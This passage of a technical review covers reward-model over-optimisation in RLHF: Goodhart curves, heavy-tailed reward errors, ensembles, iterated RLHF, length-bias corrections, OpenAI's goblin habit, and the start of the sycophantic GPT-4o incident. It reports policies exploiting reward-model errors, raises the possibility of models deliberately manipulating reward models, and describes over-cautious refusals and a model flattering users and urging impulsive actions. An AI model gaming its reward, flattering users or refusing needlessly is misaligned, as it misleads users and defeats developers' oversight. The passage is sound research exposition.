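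The experiment supports the shape of the curve more than the explanation for it. The theory assumes that answers' gold rewards are independent, so learning that one answer is good reveals nothing about similar answers. Real reward models are useful because they do generalise from one answer to similar ones. The researchers also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The gains may have come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons. The researchers also didn't train a policy. They used best-of-N and reweighted sampled answers to imitate the optimum of the RLHF objective.

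### When a few errors are enormous

Limiting the KL divergence should keep the policy close to answers that the reward model can score accurately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Extreme errors are then still rare, but far more common than under a normal distribution.

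A policy can exploit such errors by occasionally giving answers that the reward model greatly overrates. Suppose it gives answers with an error above t in a fraction 1/t of cases and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average proxy reward by at least about one point, whatever the value of t. The table shows the KL divergence when the reference policy's chance of an error above t is 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) and when it is exp(−t) (light-tailed).

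| Errors above | Share of the policy's answers | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With heavy tails, this construction can produce a gain of any size in proxy reward while the divergence shrinks towards zero. Since 999 answers in 1,000 are as good as before, true quality hardly changes. The large rise in score and tiny divergence would look ideal to a developer, but users would have gained nothing. With light tails this can't happen, because a small divergence allows only a small gain in the score.

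Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. This can fail when errors depend on quality. Suppose the reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large random errors on middling ones. Even if those errors are light-tailed and average zero, the highest scores will go to middling answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, and strong enough selection will bring quality back to where it started.

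The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were roughly normal on 16,000 answers written by a Llama chat model, but its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. The researchers also used a search algorithm to find strings that the larger model overrated. A policy that gave the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. They could not search every possible string, so heavier tails might still exist, but they found no way for a policy to get a huge score from this reward model with only a small divergence.

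If reward models are light-tailed, the reassuring result seems to rule out the decline in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the decline occurs because errors depend on quality, as in the fluent nonsense example, where the overrated answers were also bad. Developers can remove heavy tails by capping the score, but a cap wouldn't help with errors of this kind.

### Testing the remedies

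Stopping training early works if developers know when quality peaks, but they can't tell that from the proxy score. A KL penalty acted much like early stopping in the original experiment and has the same limitation. It also widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards at a given KL divergence.

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust scores on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies on the same comparisons. The proxies differed only in the starting values of the scalar head and the order of the data. The researchers combined the five scores in three ways:

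- the average
- the lowest score
- the average minus λ times the variance of the scores

Taking the lowest of the proxies' scores, or subtracting λ times their variance from their average, is pessimistic because disagreement lowers the combined score. Suppose five proxies score one answer 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and another 4.5, 1.5, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.5. The second answer has the higher average (2.1 against 2.0) because one proxy overrates it. Both pessimistic methods prefer the first answer. Its lowest score is 1.9, against 1.4 for the second, and with λ at 0.5 its average minus the variance penalty is 2.00, against 1.38.

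The gold reward model in this experiment had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies in the main tests had 44 million. The researchers ran each test with correct labels and again with 25% of the labels reversed. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final gold reward over single proxies by about 30% when the labels were correct and about 75% when they were noisy. Neither pessimistic method over-optimised, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy.

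PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic scores reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it without noticeably lowering gold reward. With a single proxy, Coste and colleagues needed a coefficient of 0.2, which made the final policy considerably worse. The ensemble therefore helped mainly by letting the policy move further from its starting point safely.

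An ensemble can detect only errors that its members don't share. If labellers preferred confident advice that kills the basil, all five reward models will score it highly, leaving no disagreement to penalise. Randomly reversed labels are a favourable test for ensembles because each proxy can react to them differently. In *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023), ensembles did better when their members came from separately pretrained language models than when they differed only in later training. This fits the evidence that the base model influences how a reward model scores qualities that the comparisons don't settle. But even these ensembles did not eliminate over-optimisation, because all their members shared some errors.

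Ensembles also need more compute, since several networks have to score every answer. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less, in which several heads share one network or developers average the parameters of several reward models into one. Heads that share a network presumably make more of the same errors than separate networks do.

Fresh comparisons can correct errors that all the reward models share, provided that the labellers recognise them. Developers can collect such comparisons by repeating the RLHF steps with the newest policy, which researchers call iterated RLHF. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for it. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gold reward is

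d × (a − b × log d + b × log k).

Using k rounds instead of one adds b × d × log k to the gold reward. With the invented coefficients from before (a = 0.6 and b = 0.2), four rounds covering the same total distance of 7.4 would raise the gold reward from 1.48 to 3.53. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from one to two. The calculation assumes that the distances covered in each round can be summed and that a and b stay the same in every round.

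Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In each round, the gold model labelled new answers to 1,000 prompts. After the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed above zero even at high divergences for policies restarted from the original policy each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

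Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. The last reward model then had four times as much data as the first, which alone would have helped. But reward models trained only on the latest comparisons also produced much better policies than the first round did, so the fresh comparisons also helped.

Restarting from the original policy in every round was the most reliable option. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Once a policy had over-optimised, a better reward model often could not repair it. This result is compatible with the formula, which assumes that each round continues from the last, because the formula is about short rounds and every round here was long enough to over-optimise. Developers who want to keep building on the same policy should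 therefore stop each round early.

### Over-optimisation in DPO

Rafailov and colleagues measured over-optimisation in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. When β was small and the policy could move far, it often did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data, so over-optimisation doesn't require repeated passes over the same comparisons. IPO was the least affected. Correcting for summary length did not remove the problem.

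Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than they are for either formula.

The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion one was much more resistant. This can be reconciled with the earlier finding that policy size hardly matters, because in DPO the policy's own probabilities define the implicit reward. A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, and larger reward models resisted over-optimisation in the earlier experiment too. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) also points out that the earlier finding comes from only two policy sizes.

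### What a gold reward model can't show about people

In these experiments, the gold reward is correct by definition. The experiments measure how far a proxy departs from another reward model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the gap between the labels and what people actually want.

The riddle shows how large that gap can be. Among 30,000 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was a pothole, described as a structural weakness that lets in water and damages passing vehicles. Its gold score was 0.55, compared with 0.48 for "A sponge", the usual solution, so the extra sampling had improved the answer according to the gold reward.

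Gold and proxy models can also share errors, especially when they come from the same family of language models, as they did in the original experiment. If both overrate the same kind of nonsense, the gold reward will keep rising as the policy produces more of it, and the experiment will understate over-optimisation. The gold model is least reliable at high divergences, where the policy's answers differ most from those the gold model was trained on.

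Using human approval as the gold reward would not remove the problem. In experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, people approved of more answers after RLHF, although the share of correct answers barely changed. A gold reward model that perfectly predicted their approval would therefore have shown an improvement. Randomly reversed labels also do not imitate real disagreement, which comes mostly from unclear prompts and differences in taste.

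Developers therefore can't take a safe KL divergence from these curves and apply it to a policy trained on human preferences. They can expect the gains to slow and perhaps reverse, but to find out when, they need judgements from people with enough time and information to catch errors. Gao and colleagues also warned that the trends might break down for more capable models that could deliberately manipulate the reward model, which they did not think their own models could do.

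## When removing one bias strengthens another

When a reward model overrates long answers, a policy trained on corrected scores can be worse than one trained on the original scores, even if the correction appears to work. Developers can correct the model by, for example, subtracting points for length or removing a direction from the network. They then usually test it on a fixed collection of answers, checking that length no longer predicts the score and that the model agrees with human comparisons as often as before.

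This can happen because the test and the training involve different answers. Developers test the reward model on a fixed set of answers, called the audit distribution. The policy-induced distribution consists of the answers the trained policy writes, weighted by how often it writes them. Two features can be unrelated in the audit distribution but closely related in the policy-induced distribution.

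Suppose a reward model gives half a point for a long answer and half a point for a confident one. The audit set contains equal numbers of all four combinations of long or short and confident or hedged. The reference policy writes mostly long, hedged answers and short, confident ones, because hedging makes an answer longer. The developers subtract the half point for length and train a policy to the optimum of the RLHF objective with β = 0.5.

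| Kind of answer | Share of audit set | Share from reference policy | After training on original scores | After training on corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, confident | 25% | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| Long, hedged | 25% | 40% | 36% | 22% |
| Short, confident | 25% | 40% | 36% | 58% |
| Short, hedged | 25% | 10% | 3% | 5% |

The correction works as the developers intended in the audit set, where length no longer affects the score and confidence is still worth half a point. But the trained policy now gives confident answers 73% of the time instead of 61%. The bonus for length had mostly benefited hedged answers, which partly offset the bonus for confidence until the correction removed it. If the reference policy had written all four kinds of answer equally often, the share of confident answers would have been 73% with or without the correction.

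According to Lamparth and colleagues, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO's implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on data like the training pairs, but substantially on answers sampled from the trained policy. Adding a length penalty shortened the answers, but in 11 of 12 settings with a penalty, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in implicit reward among the policy's own answers.

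### A length penalty that made a policy less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for cases where correcting one bias leads the policy to exploit another feature and true quality doesn't improve. To look for it in real training, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Llama model scored the answers, and the researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They did twelve runs, four with each penalty, using different random seeds.

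They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where the policy only had to name a letter. They also used TriviaQA, which has open-ended questions, and had the policy write each answer in its own words and state the probability that it was right. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the TriviaQA answers.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
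|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The larger penalty shortened answers by a sixth and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, so a developer who checked only those two results would have seen no problem. But the policy also got far more trivia questions wrong, stated slightly more confidence in its answers, and became worse at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. These three changes were statistically significant at a penalty of 8. At a penalty of 4 they were smaller and at or near the limit of what four seeds could detect. Training without a penalty changed none of these measures much, so the damage came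 from the penalty and not from RLHF alone.

Lamparth and colleagues explain the result much as in the example above. Hedges make answers longer, reward models tend to score confident answers higher, and a length penalty further rewards dropping hedges. They conclude that the penalty did hidden harm and that the policy came to exploit the bias toward confidence instead of the one toward length. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and 15 of those 19 extra points came from the fall in accuracy. A policy that had become worse at answering trivia, without a matching drop in its stated confidence, would produce a similar pattern. They acknowledge that they did not test whether confidence had come to have a greater effect on the scores of the policy's own answers. Repeating the run with a reward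 model that gave no bonus for confidence would help settle this.

The size of the fall in accuracy is also uncertain. The 95% interval is 29% to 52% at a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens, compared with 53% to 58% without a penalty. The penalties may also have been unusually harsh. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compares its method with a penalty of 0.001 points per token, and the penalty of 8 is 80 times as large. The reward models may score on different scales, so this comparison is rough, but a milder penalty might have done much less harm.

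The policy did not become clearly more sycophantic. When a user questioned a correct answer, the policy switched to a wrong one 58% of the time after training without a penalty, 65% with a penalty of 4 and 60% with a penalty of 8. The rate was already 65% before training, which the researchers think left little room for an increase.

Other features can also replace length. In an experiment cited by Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of penalty in PPO to three other language models. The policies' win rates still fell late in training, this time because the policies were too cautious and refused requests. Miao and colleagues showed this with examples but did not compare refusal rates with those of a policy trained without the penalty.

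We can't always predict whether removing one bias will strengthen or weaken another. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the post, which suggests that a length penalty might encourage sycophancy. But when the researchers measured sycophancy by asking each model separately for a yes-or-no verdict, they found no reliable link with length. Other research they cite found that a policy trained to exploit a preference for verbosity also became more sycophantic, which suggests that a length penalty might instead reduce sycophancy.

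### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies, one trained on the original scores and one on the corrected scores. They check whether the policies differ in true quality or in the average of any irrelevant feature other than the targeted one. A feature is irrelevant if true quality doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed.

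If quality rises and the other irrelevant features stay the same, the correction is a success. If quality rises but another irrelevant feature changes, it is a success with side effects. If another irrelevant feature changes while quality stays the same or falls, it is a substitution. If quality falls and no other feature changes, the developers have overcorrected. If neither quality nor any other irrelevant feature changes, the correction has had no effect that matters.

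Counting stated confidence as irrelevant and TriviaQA accuracy as true quality, the run with a penalty of 8 is a case of harmful substitution.

Overcorrection can happen in two ways. The developers may have subtracted too much, in which case a weaker correction would help. Or the feature may have carried useful information, since some answers are long because they are thorough. Bu and colleagues (2025) found that two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which people preferred the longer answer.

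The outcome can also depend on which answers the developers used to estimate the bias. In one simulation, the score varied nonlinearly with length, and changing only the average length of the audit answers moved the estimated weight on length from 1.0 to −1.4. With the same reward model and reference policy, the same method then produced a success with side effects instead of a harmful substitution.

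### Why an audit can't identify the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure calculated from the audit distribution alone can reliably distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection. The result covers accuracy on pairs, correlations with length and any combination of such measures, and it holds even if the developers know the true quality of every audit answer.

The proof constructs four situations that look identical in the audit but have different outcomes. Each answer has three features, which we can call length, confidence and accuracy. True quality is accuracy alone, but the reward model adds all three with equal weight. The correction removes length from the sum. In the audit set, the three features are unrelated. The four situations differ only in the reference policy. They share the same reward model, correction and audit answers, so every audit measure has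 the same value in each.

If the reference policy's features follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, training moves the average of each feature by

(the sum, over all features, of reward weight × correlation with that feature) / β.

Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence and average accuracy, each by −1/β times the correlation between that trait and length. The table shows the results for β = 1, with accuracy and confidence unrelated throughout.

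| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the paper's own version, any correlation between length and confidence is positive, so removing the length bonus makes the policy less confident. This still counts as a side effect or a substitution, because the classification covers any change in an irrelevant feature, even one that developers would welcome.

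The proof assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of the RLHF objective and that scores, true quality and features are bounded. The researchers meet the second condition by cutting off the tails of the normal distributions. The proof also assumes that no feature duplicates the others and that each can vary while the rest stay fixed. Real features can break this last assumption, since a very short answer can't contain many exclamation marks. The normal distributions and the simple sum are used only to make the calculation easy.

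The most important condition is that the audit answers do not come from the reference policy. If they do come from it and β is known, developers can estimate what both trained policies would do by weighting each answer by exp(score/β), once with the original scores and once with the corrected ones. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference policy rarely writes, because the sample will contain few of them.

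The theorem shows that four such situations exist, but not how often real corrections go wrong. Nor does it show that audits are useless. In the experiments by Wen, Lou and colleagues, accuracy on fixed pairs predicted how well policies turned out, though imperfectly. An audit still can't guarantee that a particular correction worked.

A second theorem states that developers can identify the outcome if they also measure true quality and the irrelevant features in the answers of both trained policies. This is nearly true by definition, because those measurements define the outcomes. The measurements are difficult to obtain in practice.

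### Published length corrections

*CoLD* (2025) describes several existing ways to correct for length. The simplest subtracts a penalty proportional to it. Another, locally weighted regression, estimates the typical score of answers of about the same length and subtracts that estimate. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds the correction into training. A second model learns to predict the score from length, and the reward model's loss becomes

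|correlation between its scores and the second model's predictions| + Bradley–Terry loss.

A low correlation between score and length is weak evidence that such a method works, because training has minimised something very close to it.

Lamparth and colleagues tested two published corrections on the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' study. One was a version of locally weighted regression by Huang and colleagues. The other, which Fein and Lamparth had helped to develop, used a probe to remove a length direction. The researchers took each reward model's highest-scoring answer out of 64 for each AlpacaEval prompt and GSM8K maths problem, before and after correction.

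On AlpacaEval, the regression reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones best-of-N chooses between, the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The length-adjusted win rates in the table compare the answers chosen after correction with those chosen before, so 50% means no change.

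| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, original | After regression | After probe | Win rate, regression | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
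| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The regression turned a preference for long answers into a preference for short ones in all three Skywork models. This can happen when prompts that call for long answers also tend to get high scores. Suppose scores rise by 0.3 points per 100 words across all prompts, but by only 0.1 among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting 0.3 points per 100 words removes the overall trend but leaves a penalty of 0.2 points per 100 words among answers to the same prompt.

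On the maths problems, the regression had the opposite effect and left all five models favouring longer solutions. This may be because hard problems lead to long solutions and low scores, so correcting for the overall trend gives long solutions extra points. The accuracy of the AllenAI model's chosen solutions fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while accuracy for the other models changed by less than a percentage point.

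The probe did better, bringing the correlation within prompts closer to zero in every model on AlpacaEval and improving the win rate in four of the five. In the AllenAI model, however, it lowered the win rate more than the regression did, even though it almost eliminated the correlation. Removing a bias therefore doesn't guarantee better answers, even when the bias is removed from the comparisons that matter for selection.

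Most of these differences in win rate are small, and the researchers used the same regression strength for every reward model. Length was the only feature they measured, so they can't say whether the failures were substitutions or overcorrections.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published papers on correcting biases in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to show that a correction worked without side effects. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these, the regression and the probe, the evidence came from the new tests. Twelve others reported that the trained policy improved, but didn't measure enough other features to rule out side effects. The other thirteen didn't measure the quality of a trained policy. None of the 30 measured confidence in a trained policy's answers, although it is one of the features a length correction is most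 likely to affect.

Tests of general ability don't fill this gap. In the GRPO experiment, MMLU accuracy held steady while the policy's trivia answers got worse. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* trained policies with PPO on several length-corrected reward models and reports that reasoning and knowledge did not suffer. This is better evidence than an audit, but it could miss a similar decline.

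### Checking the trained policy

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims to have corrected a bias should:

- use the reward model, with and without the correction, for best-of-N selection or a short training run, and report how the quality of the answers changes
- measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy in those answers, whichever feature the correction targets
- report the spread of the scores before and after, because a correction can change their scale and so change how strongly training favours high scores
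- repeat the test with at least two reference policies from different model families

If quality falls, they also recommend trying weaker versions of the correction. If a weaker version improves on the original scores, the developers had subtracted too much. If none does, the correction has probably removed something useful. Whoever judges quality should not apply the same criteria as the reward model, or the test will only show that the policy has learned to satisfy those criteria.

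These checks take much more compute than an audit. Comparing two versions of a reward model on two reference policies with four seeds takes 16 training runs, and adding three weaker versions of the correction brings the total to 40. The GRPO experiment shows that even four seeds can leave a moderate effect uncertain. Best-of-N takes far less compute, because developers can generate one set of answers and use every version of the reward model to select from it. But it may miss rare habits that training would make common.

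The results also depend on which features the developers measure. Lamparth and colleagues say a clean result should be reported as "no substitution within the measured panel", since the policy may have changed in a way nobody measured. The automated search by Wang and colleagues could suggest features to add, including odd ones such as triple spacing, but developers would still have to measure them in the trained policy's answers.

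The more features developers test, the more false alarms they get. If they test 20 unrelated features at the usual 5% significance level, a correction that changes none of them will still appear to change at least one 64% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues accept this risk because they would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real substitution. Averages can also hide changes. If a policy became more confident when wrong and less confident when right, its average confidence might not change.

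Someone also has to decide which features are irrelevant. A feature that is partly useful, as length often is, counts as relevant, so the checks would not detect a policy that began to overuse it. The researchers accept that their method will therefore miss some substitutions.

Measuring quality directly avoids part of this problem, because developers can detect a fall in quality without knowing which feature caused it. Developers who can run only a few checks should probably start by measuring quality on tasks that resemble what users will ask for.

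## Tracing a policy's behaviour back to a reward signal

Developers often start with an odd habit in a trained policy and have to work back to its cause. Suppose users complain that a chatbot ends most of its answers with "You've got this!". The reward model may have taught it the habit. But the policy may also have copied the line from the sample answers it learned to imitate, or inherited it from the base model. Four findings together would make a strong case that the reward was responsible:

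- The line became more common during reinforcement learning.
- The reward model scores answers with the line higher than otherwise similar answers without it.
- Most of the policy's gain in reward disappears when researchers compare answers with the line only to each other, and do the same for answers without it.
- A policy retrained without the bonus for the line uses it less.

To check whether the habit grew, researchers can give the same prompts to copies of the policy saved before, during and after reinforcement learning. If 60% of answers already ended with the line before reinforcement learning, the reward didn't introduce the habit, though it may have preserved it. If the share grew from 1% to 60%, the base model can't be the whole explanation, but the cause could still be something else that changed during the run, such as the mix of prompts or a second reward. Comparing two released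 versions of a chatbot gives even weaker evidence, because developers usually change the imitation data and the rewards between releases.

Counterfactual pairs show whether the reward model would push a policy towards the line, but not whether it did. The reward model that favoured triple spacing can't reinforce it in a policy that never writes triple spaces. A habit can also become more common without being rewarded directly. If the line usually appears in warm answers and the reward model favours warmth, training will make the line more common too.

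Comparing scores separately among answers with and without a feature, such as a particular line, shows how much of the gain in reward is associated with that feature. If scores rose by 0.3 points overall but hardly rose within either group, then nearly all the gain is due to the line or to something that accompanies it, such as a warm tone, and this comparison can't separate the two.

Retraining without the reward bonus is the most direct test, because it changes the suspected cause and measures the effect. The two runs must differ only in the reward. If developers also delete the line from the imitation data, a drop in the habit's frequency could come from either change. If the habit persists without the bonus, the imitation data or the base model is the more likely cause.

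### How much of the reward gain came from length

Researchers have applied this reasoning most thoroughly to length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama policies with reward models trained on three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes on the technical forum StackExchange. In RLCD, a language model was instructed to write good and bad answers, and those instructions determined the labels.

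The researchers sorted answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after PPO. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, estimates how much the reward would have risen if length had not changed.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
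| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain among answers of similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain left with length held fixed | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came with longer answers. Only about 2.0% of it remained when answers of similar length were compared, and this estimate is rough because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL penalty, the policy's answers averaged only 120 tokens, and the share rose to a still small 15.1%. Length could add less to the Stack policy's reward because its answers were close to the maximum length from the start.

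These shares don't prove that the reward models rewarded length itself, since a longer answer can also contain more information. Other results suggest that they relied on length heavily. The WebGPT labels favoured longer answers only slightly, and always choosing the longer one would have matched them just 55.7% of the time. The WebGPT reward model apparently strengthened this tendency, since its scores for eight answers to the same prompt had an average correlation of 0.72 with length.

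Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward models with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. They used language models instead of people to judge each trained policy against the model it started from. The policy trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The policies trained with real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. An improvement in judged quality is therefore poor evidence that a policy learned anything subtle from its reward model.

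Training on the length formula also changed more than the length of answers. On WebGPT, the policy trained on it averaged 118 tokens per answer and won 56% of comparisons. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy raised the average to 141 tokens but won only 48%. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy lengthened its answers by adding description. If so, a policy can acquire a habit that its reward never measured, and someone searching the reward for a bonus on that habit would find none.

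For the retraining test, Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons until longer answers won as often as shorter ones, then trained new reward models and policies. On Stack, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and the judges preferred them to the original PPO policy's answers 57% of the time. This is good evidence that the preference data had caused the long answers on Stack. On WebGPT, however, the reward model trained on balanced data was barely better than chance, with 52.6% accuracy. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation.

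Another change to the training data shows why the policy itself has to be measured. The researchers added comparisons in which the losing answer was written for a different prompt. On RLCD, this reduced the correlation between reward score and answer length from 0.67 to 0.43, but the retrained policy's answers grew from 94 to 112 tokens.

Later work has reused the method more than the numbers. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) penalised reward models during training for depending on length, and reports that PPO worked better with these models than with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. The four newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored padded solutions lower, so a current policy that writes long answers does not necessarily do so because its reward model favours them.

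### OpenAI's goblins

A case from OpenAI includes several of these kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI says the habit may have started earlier.

Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one called Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore almost 80 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere. This didn't yet show that a reward was responsible, because the instructions for Nerdy told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, and those instructions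 alone might lead it to mention goblins occasionally.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers containing either word.

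OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in score. The smallest number of datasets that could produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. If those datasets were independent and the reward were unrelated to creatures, a result at least that lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A more serious alternative explanation is that the reward may have favoured playful metaphors in general, and this model happened to use goblins in them. The answers being compared came from the same tasks, but they didn't differ only in whether they mentioned a goblin, and those that did were probably more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with an equally playful word and scoring both versions would show whether goblins themselves raised the reward.

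OpenAI also doesn't say what kind of reward this was. The scores could have come from a reward model trained on human preferences, an LLM judge with a rubric, or something else. The case is evidence of what a reward signal can do to a policy, but it isn't evidence that people like goblins.

OpenAI applied this reward only when training with the Nerdy instructions, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI measured how often the model mentioned creatures at different points in training, with and without the instructions, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The figures fit OpenAI's conclusion that the habit transferred from one setting to the other. However, something else in the same training could also have raised both rates, and only a run without the Nerdy reward would rule that out.

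The habit could also spread through imitation data, because developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for later training. If some highly scored answers mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them more often, and its answers then provide more such examples. OpenAI searched the imitation data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were relevant to the conversation. The reward may have shaped the fine-tuning data, so the two are no longer competing explanations.

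OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's answers fell. Withdrawing it removed a set of instructions without changing the model, so the fall doesn't show what retraining would do. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. Doing both is sensible if the aim is to get rid of goblins, but if later models mention fewer of them, the result won't show how much each change contributed.

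GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblin mentions. Its public version never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so withdrawing the personality had evidently not removed the behaviour from the models. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it as forbidding talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

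The evidence that the Nerdy reward contributed to the habit is fairly strong. OpenAI observed that creature words became more common during training, and found that the reward scored answers containing them higher than other answers to the same tasks. It did not report how much of the gain in reward remained when the use of creature words was held fixed, or the result of retraining a model with only that reward removed. It is still unclear how much of the habit came from the reward and how much came from reusing the model's answers in training.

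### User ratings and the sycophantic GPT-4o

An earlier incident at OpenAI had more serious consequences, and its cause is less certain. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

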